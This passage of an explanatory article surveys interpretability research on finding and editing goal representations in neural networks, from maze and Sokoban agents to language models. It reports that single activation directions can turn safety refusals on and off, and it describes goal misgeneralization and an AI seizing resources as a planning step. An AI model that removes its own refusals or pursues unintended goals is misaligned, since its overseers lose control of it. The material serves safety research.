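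Many such directions can exist because the MLP compresses 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also changed facts this way in the larger GPT-2 XL, such as by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part. They recommend searching in the residual stream, since information cannot bypass a patch there, and checking what a direction does beyond its effect on the output.

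### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions are facts about how a network represents things, and that a good method should find them.

The small network shows why. Instead of h₁, h₂ and h₃, one can describe its hidden layer by three other perpendicular directions, (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On ordinary inputs these contribute x, −x and x to the output, so the network computes x − x + x. Patching along (1, 1, 0) changes only the first term, giving x′ − x + x = x′. On this description (1, 1, 0) was never dormant, because it always contributed x and (−1, 1, 0) cancelled it. Makelov and colleagues accept that their labels are artificial in the small network, but reply that redescribing a real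 model this way would require mixing activations from different components, such as attention heads and MLPs, which seem to do different jobs.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the test of removing the disconnected part. They apply it to (0, 0, 1), the direction that everyone agrees is faithful. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect, so a faithful direction fails the test.

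This calculation depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. The remainder is shorter than 1, and the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. Either way, the test cannot identify the faithful direction here, because the network has a single output and every direction that affects that output leaves the same remainder apart from its length. In GPT-2 the MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can tell directions apart.

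The other objections concern the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that if a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, it has lost about half its preference by the table's measure but still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts half the preference is important even if it cannot change the answer alone. The experiment on facts is more open to objection because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return one particular answer.

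The remaining dispute is whether the MLP takes no part in the task or contains strong signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true mechanism to settle this, but they find exact cancellation in so many layers implausible. The result with random weights seems the best argument for their view. If a search finds a working direction regardless of what the layer has learned, the direction is poor evidence of what the layer has learned. For a claim about goals, this weakness in the evidence matters more than whether the direction is called an "illusion".

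### Edits that leave the natural range

We can also ask whether the edited state could ever occur without an edit. In the small network, ordinary activations always have the form (x, 0, x), so (3, 2, 1) never does. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states *divergent representations* and shows that interventions commonly produce them.

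Patching can move activations outside their natural range even when every patched value comes from a natural activation. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, √2·r from the centre. Grant and colleagues extend this argument to nearly every shape. They also tested adding average differences, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than would be expected from comparing natural activations with each other. Some published experiments multiply a feature by as much as 15.

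Divergence is *harmless* if it does not affect later computation. For example, if a weight matrix W and a change δ satisfy Wδ = 0, the next layer receives W(h + δ) = Wh. Divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in ways that the test does not reveal. In the small network, patching h₃ produces (1, 0, 5), which is also unnatural because h₁ and h₃ normally match, but the divergence is harmless because nothing uses h₁. Patching along (1, 1, 0) produces (3, 2, 1), and this divergence is pernicious because the patch's effect comes entirely from a unit that is otherwise never active.

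Whether divergence does harm also depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to send an agent to another corner may not care which pathway the edit uses, but someone who claims to have found the agent's own goal has to. Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence of DAS in a 7-billion-parameter language model by penalising it during the search, without losing accuracy. They call this a first step because the penalty in that experiment reduces all divergence, not only the pernicious kind.

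### Hidden pathways with a known answer

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful edits used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026) address this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit becomes active only when activations along a particular direction exceed their highest level on any test prompt, so ordinary behaviour on those prompts doesn't change. After an edit, the researchers can switch the pathways off and see whether the result depended on them.

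One task was to make the model choose the other pronoun after a phrase about, say, a king or a queen. In GPT-2 with the planted pathways, DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples after the researchers excluded the direction that worked in the original model and the 32 directions in which the activations varied most. In each success, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the chosen pronoun's margin over the other. The same restricted search succeeded on 1.3% of examples in unmodified GPT-2. A researcher who saw only the success rates could have concluded that the model stores gender in a second place.

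Even when DAS could use any direction in GPT-2, including the true ones, 90% to 95% of its successes on this task came mainly through the planted pathways, because those were easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism. The share was at most about 7% on a task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, where GPT-2's own signal is strong.

On the pronoun task, distrusting edits that moved activations far from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting edits that succeeded by the wrong mechanism. Two distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, because these edits tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger one.

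Looking at what happened later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen reran each edit while holding every later MLP neuron within its range on ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of their range, partly because the test is designed to detect this. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations helped on some tasks but was close to chance on others.

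These experiments show what hidden pathways could do, but not how often they occur naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen excluded only one main direction of variation in Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes depended heavily on such neurons. Success after excluding the supposedly true direction can therefore also mean that the genuine signal covers more directions than the researcher removed. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the restricted search's successes on the verb task did depend heavily on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because the model has no planted pathway to check them against. The low figures elsewhere don't rule out much either,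 since the same test caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathways kept every neuron within its range.

### Effects larger than the whole state can produce

A learned direction can also exaggerate a mechanism's effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) discusses a published sentiment direction that scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. If the score measured what the network computes, part of the state would contribute more than the whole state.

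Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In the small network, replacing all the hidden units moves the output from 1 to 5, an effect of 4. Patching only the single direction with the largest effect, roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), moves the output to 9.3, an effect of 8.3. The remaining directions would push it back by 4.3. This direction mixes h₃ with the disconnected and dormant units, and it describes the network less well than h₃ alone.

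Whether a search ends up there depends on its training objective. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a patch for making the desired answer more likely. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the resulting direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead penalised the difference between the patch's effect and the effect of replacing the input, and the two effects came close to matching across fourteen models at the last state before the output. At earlier layers, the usual version of DAS produced effects even where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

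They propose copying the whole state as the reference because it involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. The comparison needs care when the patch covers only part of a layer, because a small effect at one position does not show that the position is irrelevant. In the movie-review task, two words differ between the inputs, and copying the state at either word alone moves the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the other word still carries the old information.

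### Adding a direction and removing it

Even an edit that uses the network's own pathway may show only that the direction is sufficient. To find out whether the behaviour needs it, the researcher has to take it away. Where steering adds αv to the activations h, removing a direction v of length 1 leaves

h − (v·h) v.

Adding the direction tests whether it can produce the behaviour when the network would not otherwise show it, and removing the direction tests whether the behaviour stops in cases where it would normally occur.

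Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compare refusals that come from safety training with refusals in general, such as when someone instructs the model to decline every request, in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. For safety refusals, they obtained directions from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. For general refusals, they gave the model the same harmless question with either a refusing or a helpful answer. They used one, two, three or five directions at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the response stayed coherent.

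A single direction was enough to turn safety refusals on and off in both models tested. However, different ways of computing it gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. So a direction that passes both tests may still not be *the* variable that the model uses to refuse.

General refusals were different. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding more than three directions brought little further improvement, yet removing the directions did little to stop refusals in any of four test settings. Someone who had only added directions might have thought that three of them captured refusal. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the directions did affect refusals, but it also made many responses incoherent, so the directions probably carry information that the model needs for other things. Removing the safety direction barely affected general refusals either. The same behaviour can thus depend on different internal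 states in different contexts, although this evidence comes from two fairly small models, with 50 prompts in each setting and another language model as the judge.

Suppose adding a "key" direction makes an agent fetch keys, but removing it doesn't stop the agent. The added direction may work through a pathway that the agent doesn't normally use, or the agent may represent the key in several places. Makelov and colleagues also mention backup components that become active only when something else fails. The removal result therefore counts against the claim that this direction alone guides the agent, but it doesn't show that the direction is unused.

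Successful removal can also mislead. An agent that stops fetching keys may have lost its goal, or it may no longer be able to see, plan or walk. Researchers have to check that it still does other things normally, as Wang and colleagues did by counting only coherent responses. Setting the activation along a direction to zero can also take the network out of its natural range if activations along that direction are never normally near zero.

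### Steering that works only on average

The average effect of a vector can hide large differences between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines this in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that vectors that have the intended effect on average can have little effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others, and that some behaviours can hardly be steered at all. Suppose a vector raises an agent's chance of fetching the key by 40 percentage points on half of the grids and lowers it by 20 points on the rest. The average effect is an increase of 10 points, but we could hardly call the vector the agent's "desire for the key".

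Braun finds that two properties of the training data predict how reliably a vector steers. Steering is more reliable when the differences between paired examples with and without the behaviour point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It is also more reliable when the vector separates the two kinds of examples well. Researchers can check both properties before steering.

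Braun also compared seven types of training prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the failures come partly from how the model represents the behaviour, not just from a poor choice of prompts. Braun attributes them to many behaviours being too complex for a single direction to capture.

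Unreliable steering is ambiguous evidence about whether a model has a goal. The model may have a goal that no single direction captures, or the vector may represent something that merely accompanies the goal in the training examples. Steering more strongly may not show which is true, because high strengths can degrade the text the model produces.

### A checklist for goal features

Suppose editing a direction sends an agent to a different place, and a researcher concludes that the direction represents the place the agent is trying to reach. That claim should pass five checks.

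1. *Compare it with random directions of equal size.* Add several random vectors of the same length at the same place. The claim fails if the agent changes course in the intended way about as often as before, as happened in the grid-world experiment. The preference study discussed later uses this control too. Passing it is only a modest achievement. In GPT-2's residual stream, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with any given direction, so it rarely disturbs anything in particular. If the direction came from a search, repeat the search after randomising the weights of that layer. An equally strong result would mean that the search can succeed whatever the layer has learned.

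2. *Copy the whole state.* Take the complete state at the same place from a run in which the agent was heading for the other target. The warning sign is a direction that moves the agent when the whole state doesn't, or moves it much further. The direction may be using a dormant pathway, or the search may have inflated its effect. Since two real signals could also cancel in the whole state, the researcher should then remove the direction's disconnected part and see whether the effect survives.

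3. *Stay within the natural activation range.* Record how large the activations become in ordinary runs, both at the edit and in later layers. The edit fails if it needs a strength that never occurs naturally, a question one could also ask about the maze network's single-activation edit. It also fails if the effect disappears when later neurons have to stay within their usual ranges. Passing does not exclude an unusual combination of individually normal activations.

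4. *Remove the direction as well as adding it.* If the agent still reaches its usual target after removal, the direction is at most one of several routes to the behaviour. If the agent wanders or bumps into walls, the removal has damaged something more general. The clearest success is an agent that no longer heads for the target but still moves competently and does its other tasks.

5. *Test held-out contexts.* Choose the direction, layer and strength on one set of grids, then test them on new layouts. For a language model, change the names, topics and wording as well, as Makelov and colleagues did when they tested their GPT-2 directions. A direction that has merely memorised its training examples will stop working on new ones. A direction that tracks something else, such as the nearest wall, may work in some layouts and backfire in others. The researcher should therefore report how often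 the edit moved the agent towards the intended target, away from it, or not at all, alongside the average.

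## Working out what a steerable target feature represents

An edit that passes all five checks very probably uses the network's own mechanism, but the researcher still has to work out what the edited feature represents. The maze network studied by Mini and colleagues is a good example because the edits succeed fairly often and the researchers ran enough experiments to compare several explanations. This line of research also largely began with that network. In 2023 the researchers believed they were the first to pinpoint goal representations in a trained policy network, which turns an agent's observations into a choice of action.

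### An agent that learned to find cheese in one corner

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the coin-collecting agent, also trained 15 networks to solve mazes. The agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach a piece of cheese, which brings a reward of 10 and ends the maze. At each step the network receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. It has no memory of earlier steps. The networks differ in where the cheese could be during training. For the network that Mini and colleagues mainly studied, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

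When the cheese can be anywhere, this agent sometimes goes to it, sometimes goes to the top-right corner, and occasionally does neither. In one maze it got within three squares of the cheese and then carried on to the corner. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend.

When the cheese always lay in the exact corner square, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned the same reward in training, and the network learned to go to that square. As Mini and colleagues point out, this can't fully explain the behaviour of the 5 × 5 network, because an agent that went to the top-right region and stopped there would usually have missed the cheese. Training therefore rewarded this network for finding the cheese itself, but it still developed a pull towards the corner.

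To find out what decides between the two, Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They then used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

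Predictions based on the three distances were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent gets the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was longer. So its choice depends at least partly on the maze. Some of the wrong predictions may be unavoidable, because the agent samples its moves at random from the network's probabilities.

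### Eleven channels and one activation

About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers found the 11 cheese-tracking channels by eye. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves when the cheese does.

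If these channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing them with the same channels from another maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior, even if the walls are completely different. The researchers tried this patch in 200 mazes, and it changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 11% of them, compared with 40% when the patch came from a maze with the cheese somewhere else. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but the changes in 11% of mazes suggest that they also carry a little other information.

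The result was less impressive when averaged over every square of 30 mazes. Patching the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when its position was random. Patching 11 other channels, picked at random, changed them by 0.60% and 0.54% in the same two conditions. The researchers had expected a larger gap for the cheese channels. They note that an average over the whole maze can hide large changes at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

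For the single-activation edit, they set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often went to the part of the maze that corresponds to the edited activation, and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, edited the activation for each square in turn, and calculated the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path to that square. If the path has n moves with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the *normalized path probability* is

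P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

which is a kind of average probability per move. On 13 × 13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

These numbers are average probabilities per move, not success rates. On a path of ten moves, an average of 0.647 gives a probability of 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, of walking straight to the target. An average of 0.695 gives about 2.6%. The agent can still arrive after a wrong turn, so the true success rate is higher, but the edit gives far from complete control. The edit works best for squares near the usual route to the top-right corner. For the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed that editing about 11 activations would bring the agent to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

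Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the researchers infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The edits' smaller effect is some evidence that they did not work through a dormant pathway, since an edit that did could easily have had a larger effect than real cheese. Setting all of channel 55 to zero also made the agent slightly less inclined to seek cheese, with no other visible effect. However, the researchers chose the edit strength of 5.5 by hand on a single maze, and it may lie outside the channel's natural range.

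### A new goal or a false belief

Channel 55 may encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, rather than its goal. A reader of the original post by Mini and colleagues raised this possibility. If it is right, moving the active spot changes the agent's belief and doesn't give it a new goal. A "belief" here can be just an internal record of a fact that the rest of the network relies on.

If someone falsely tells the shopper who wants chocolate that the only chocolate in town is at the station, the shopper will drive there. The shopper still wants chocolate, but now has a false belief about where to find it. An observer who saw only the car could mistakenly conclude that the shopper now wants to be at the station.

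The two readings make different predictions about several of the maze experiments. One experiment uses a *cheese vector*, the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. The researchers computed it once, with the agent at the start, and then added or subtracted it throughout the maze.

| Experiment | Prediction if the edit changes where the cheese seems to be | Prediction if the edit changes what the agent wants | Result |
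|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the channels from a maze with cheese far from the corner | The agent often ignores the new place, as it ignores real cheese there | The agent goes to the new place | The agent mostly went to the corner |
| Subtract the cheese vector | The agent acts as if the maze contained no cheese | The agent loses interest in cheese | Often the same as hiding the cheese |
| Subtract a vector from another maze | It works only if the cheese is in nearly the same place | It works wherever the cheese is | It worked if the cheese was within about two squares |
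| Add the cheese vector | Little changes, since the network already detects the cheese | The agent seeks cheese more strongly | No effect on cheese-seeking |

I think the experiment with vectors from other mazes is the most informative of these. A vector that reduced the desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. This one works only when the cheese is near its original location, which fits Mini and colleagues' conclusion that subtracting the vector probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at a particular place.

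The agent's lack of response to adding the vector is weaker evidence, because an agent whose desire for cheese was already at its maximum would not respond either. Subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese also had different effects on the agent's behavior in a few mazes. But random changes of similar size, unlike the vector, made the agent's movements incoherent, so the vector was not just disrupting the network.

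A third reading is that the channels encode a place to go, rather than a belief or a desire. During training, the cheese was always worth approaching, so a map of where the cheese is and a map of where to go would have been identical. The patches from mazes with distant cheese count against this reading too. The patched channels marked a place, but the agent usually went elsewhere, so some later part of the network must evaluate whether the marked place is worth going to.

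The researchers replied to the reader that the disagreement is partly about words. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they mean the part of the computation that draws the agent towards a target, where the target tracks the cheese if there is any. On that definition, changing the network's representation of where the cheese is is one way of changing the motivation. They also argue that a motivation must eventually consist of parts that don't look like motivations when examined separately. The channels also don't all have the same effect. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 affects only certain parts of the maze. The researchers suggest that each channel starts a slightly different computation that favours cheese under slightly different conditions.

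This definition is reasonable, but it gives up a distinction that matters for control. The reader pointed out that in a capable agent with complicated plans, editing a belief is not a reliable way to produce a desired kind of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket, because one would have to know what the agent wants and how it would respond to the false information. Misinforming a thief about where a safe is may protect it for an evening, but the thief will still want to steal. The researchers agreed that editing beliefs in this way is not a practical way to control very capable systems.

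A different training set-up could separate the readings. Suppose researchers trained an agent on two instructions, one to fetch the cheese and one to keep away from it, and then moved the active spot in a cheese-tracking channel to the opposite corner. If the channel represents where the cheese is, the agent should move toward that corner under the "fetch" instruction and away from it under the "keep away" instruction. If the channel represents a place to go, the agent should head for that corner under both. An edit that changed the goal should instead make the agent avoid the cheese's actual location when told to fetch it. This test wouldn't work on the original maze network, because its training never rewarded doing anything with the cheese except reaching it.

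### The pull of the corner and of nearby cheese

Even if the channels only record where the cheese is, something in the network must make the agent go there, and something else must make it go to the corner. Mini and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing several *context-dependent goals*. They came to the project from *shard theory*, which holds that training produces many small drives that particular situations activate, rather than one fixed objective. "Goal" here is broader than "final goal", since it covers anything that reliably pulls the agent in one direction.

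Leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner reduces the accuracy of the predictions most, from 82.4% to 75.9%. Leaving out either of the other distances lowers it only to about 82%. In one maze that Mini and colleagues describe, the agent makes a detour of four squares for cheese near the corner. In another, the cheese is further from the corner, and the agent won't make a detour of even two squares. An agent that simply wanted cheese and disliked walking would do the opposite.

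More surprisingly, straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. The network receives a picture of the whole maze, and its training encouraged it to reach the cheese in few steps, so its choice should depend on the length of the path rather than on how close the cheese looks across a wall. The researchers had predicted this effect of visual closeness from shard theory, and they interpret it as a drive that the sight of nearby cheese activates.

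This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the corner. Leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese reduces accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and that distance is so closely correlated with the number of steps to the cheese (0.886) that their effects are hard to separate. The researchers also examined 13 networks trained with the cheese in different regions. Straight-line distance had no effect in three of them and a slight effect in the opposite direction in one. The researchers are more confident about the effect of the number of steps. Where straight-line distance does have an effect, a simpler explanation is that the network may be using it as a rough estimate of path length. The effect would then reflect poor distance estimation rather than a separate drive.

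The corner tendency is stronger but harder to identify. Mini and colleagues built a *top-right vector* by comparing a maze with a modified version in which the agent could get further into the corner. Adding this vector to the activations made the agent more likely to go to the top right, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. In some mazes, adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly separate.

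The researchers suspect that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. But the vector comes from a maze in which a path leads further into the corner, so here too, adding it may just make the network believe that such a path exists.

The corner could be a final goal, a subgoal or the product of a heuristic. A subgoal makes little sense here because the agent can see the whole maze from the start, so it does not need to go to the corner to look for the cheese. A later analysis of the same network points towards a heuristic. In the last convolutional layer, close to where the network chooses a move, some channels seem to mean "go up" or "go right". When the cheese is in its training region, high activity in one of the "go up" channels almost always means that the path to the cheese leads up. When the cheese is elsewhere, the same channel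 often becomes active when the path to the *corner* leads up, and the agent still goes up about 95% of the time.

Setting this one channel to zero raised the agent's success rate at finding cheese from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. Part of what looks like a desire to be in the top-right corner may therefore be a signal to go up that was accurate in training but is often wrong elsewhere. Such a signal could send the agent to that corner even if no part of the network represents it as a destination.

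The cheese and the corner also don't explain everything the agent does. The researchers at first treated mazes where it went to neither as exceptions, but later called this a mistake. In one such maze, the agent normally stops short of the corner and reaches it only after they add the top-right vector.

### Retargeting the search

Some people hope to use edits like these to make an AI system safe. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes to "just retarget the search". If interpretability tools were good enough, researchers could take three steps:

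1. Find the system's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to reach a target.
3. Connect the two, so that the search aims at that concept.

A navigation app has a map, a method for finding routes and a box for the destination. Anyone can type in a new destination, and the map and the method work as well as before. Wentworth's proposal requires a trained network to have something like the destination box. It assumes that the system will have a usable internal concept of the desired target, and that training will produce a general-purpose search process that accepts different targets. The first assumption follows from a version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which says roughly that different intelligent systems tend to arrive at the same concepts.

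If both are true, the proposal solves *inner alignment*, the problem of making a system pursue the target its designers chose. It does not solve *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing a good target. Wentworth acknowledges that researchers may have to express the target in the system's own internal concepts, because the system may have no ready-made concept for it, and that they may have to repeat the edit throughout training. He also thinks the method is not robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. His main claim is that the proposal is a good baseline because it removes one hard part of the problem rather than moving it elsewhere.

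Editing the single activation in the maze is much like entering a destination, but the network responds to the new destination only where it would also have responded to cheese, and it is still drawn to the corner. None of the experiments shows that the network searches through possible routes. *Searching for Goals* was also inspired by Wentworth's proposal, and its Craftax agent seemed to have only reflexes to retarget.

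The main objections appeared in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that the systems people worry about will contain a retargetable search. He considers this a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence for it. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it may come up with ten plans and pick the best. Coming up with those ten then takes most of the intelligence. If that step has adapted to the old target, a new target only changes which of ten unsuitable plans the model picks.

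Wentworth replied that good search methods can produce their own shortcuts. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which paths to explore first. In a maze, it can get that estimate by ignoring the walls and taking the straight-line distance. This works for any destination, so the shortcut depends on the environment rather than on a particular goal. The maze network's sensitivity to straight-line distance would be consistent with this kind of search, but it would be equally consistent with a network that never searches.

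Another commenter answered with the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with fast judgements about which positions are likely to win. If someone wanted it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the search would still run, but the judgements and the tables of solved endgames would be useless. Building replacements could take as much work as building the originals. A retargeted system might therefore pursue its new goal much less competently than its old one. Someone else thought this might not matter much if researchers could retarget all the relevant systems, since even inefficient pursuit of the right goal could be enough.

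Shah also asked where the destination box would be. A system might use its search as a tool, calling it repeatedly for different subproblems, while another part chooses which ones to solve. Retargeting every call would break the system, because it could no longer work on the steps towards its goal. Wentworth proposed retargeting only the outermost call, which sets the overall problem. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built this way, but still expected real systems to depend mostly on what they had learned about their domain.

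Humans are an awkward example for both. Wentworth lists tasks from a colleague's job, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He takes this as evidence that people have a search process that can work on almost any target. But he also says that most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits. Editing only the search process would leave those habits unchanged.

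The maze network still tended to go to the corner after the researchers' edit moved the apparent location of the cheese. The edit seemed to work well for targets near the usual route to the corner, because the corner tendency also led the agent that way. For distant targets, the agent often went to the corner as before. Testing only on nearby targets would have made the network look much more retargetable than it is.

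### An agent with several targets

The maze network had only one kind of object to look for, which may be why it had channels that visibly track that object. A later master's thesis tested whether an agent with several targets also has such channels, by training a smaller network on Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze. In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys to open locks, always in the order blue, green, red, and then reaches a gem.

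The author mostly found the same channels active at different levels for different targets, though the author had expected separate channels for separate targets. The author placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and tracked each channel's activity as the agent approached. The curves for different objects had nearly the same shape, with an average correlation of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next, but they differed in height. Sparse autoencoders, which might have split the objects into separate features, reproduced the same pattern.

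This led to a surprisingly crude way of steering the agent, which was to add the same number to every activation in one layer. The test maze was a cross with no locks and one object in each arm, so the agent could go straight to any of them. Without an edit, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around, though at the most extreme settings it more often collected nothing.

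The likely explanation is that adding a constant makes the activations at the start of a game resemble those from a later stage, when the blue key is already gone and the green key is next. Activations are strongly negative over the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end.

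If so, the edit again resembles a false belief more than a new goal, because the agent still follows its usual order but behaves as though it had already completed the first step. This account doesn't explain why a negative shift favours the red key, and the author has no firm explanation either. The author also warns that the shifts push the network outside its natural range.

Setting the activations to zero is a gentler edit and gives better evidence, because zero is within their normal range. When the author did this in three arms of the cross, without changing the maze, the agent went to the fourth. It avoided the edited arms whichever objects they contained, so the edit acted on places rather than on a preference for one key over another. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior every time.

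This network uses the same channels for every target, and what differs is how active they are, so a researcher would not find a separate "blue key channel" to edit. It is uncertain how far this extends to other agents, because the thesis covers one game and one small network, and most of its results come from a single point in training.

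## Telling the targets of a plan from the goal it serves

The keys in Heist are steps on the way to a gem, and a researcher studying any agent that plans is likely to find steps like these first. An agent moving a box across a room has to keep track of the squares the box will pass through, and each square is its target for a move or two. One final goal can require dozens of such targets. They differ from one situation to the next, which suits probes, because a probe can only learn a label that varies. They are also close to the next action, so editing one has a visible effect straight away. The final goal may be the same in every situation the network has met, so it may never appear as a changing activation.

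A step also reveals little about the goal, since different goals can share the same steps. Garriga-Alonso's *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* gives the example of seizing resources, an intermediate step towards many long-term goals, so finding that an AI system plans to seize resources would not show which of those goals the plan serves.

### Reading a plan off the board

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward alone, without being given a search procedure or a model of how boxes move. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory from one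 move to the next.

The researchers suspected that the network plans square by square. For each square, they asked in which direction the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never) and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. The answers depend on the rest of the game, so the researchers could record them only after the agent had finished.

Each probe read the 32 activations at one square in one layer, yet it predicted both labels far better than a baseline probe trained on the raw board. Letting the probes read a 3 × 3 patch helped the baseline a lot and the other probes hardly at all, so the network seems to store its forecast for a square at that square. However, a baseline that reads nine squares can't compute a route across the room, so beating it shows only that the network has gathered information from elsewhere on the board. Put together, the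 forecasts for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

To test whether the agent follows these paths, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The edits targeted the agent's own route in 200 levels and a box's route in another 200. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

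| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size worked surprisingly often on the agent's own route, though their success rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. An agent may be easy to divert from a short route. The third-layer result for boxes is more convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

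After these edits, the agent took a longer route but still pushed every box onto a target. This suggests that the edited vectors represent part of its plan rather than its final goal.

### How the network extends and selects paths

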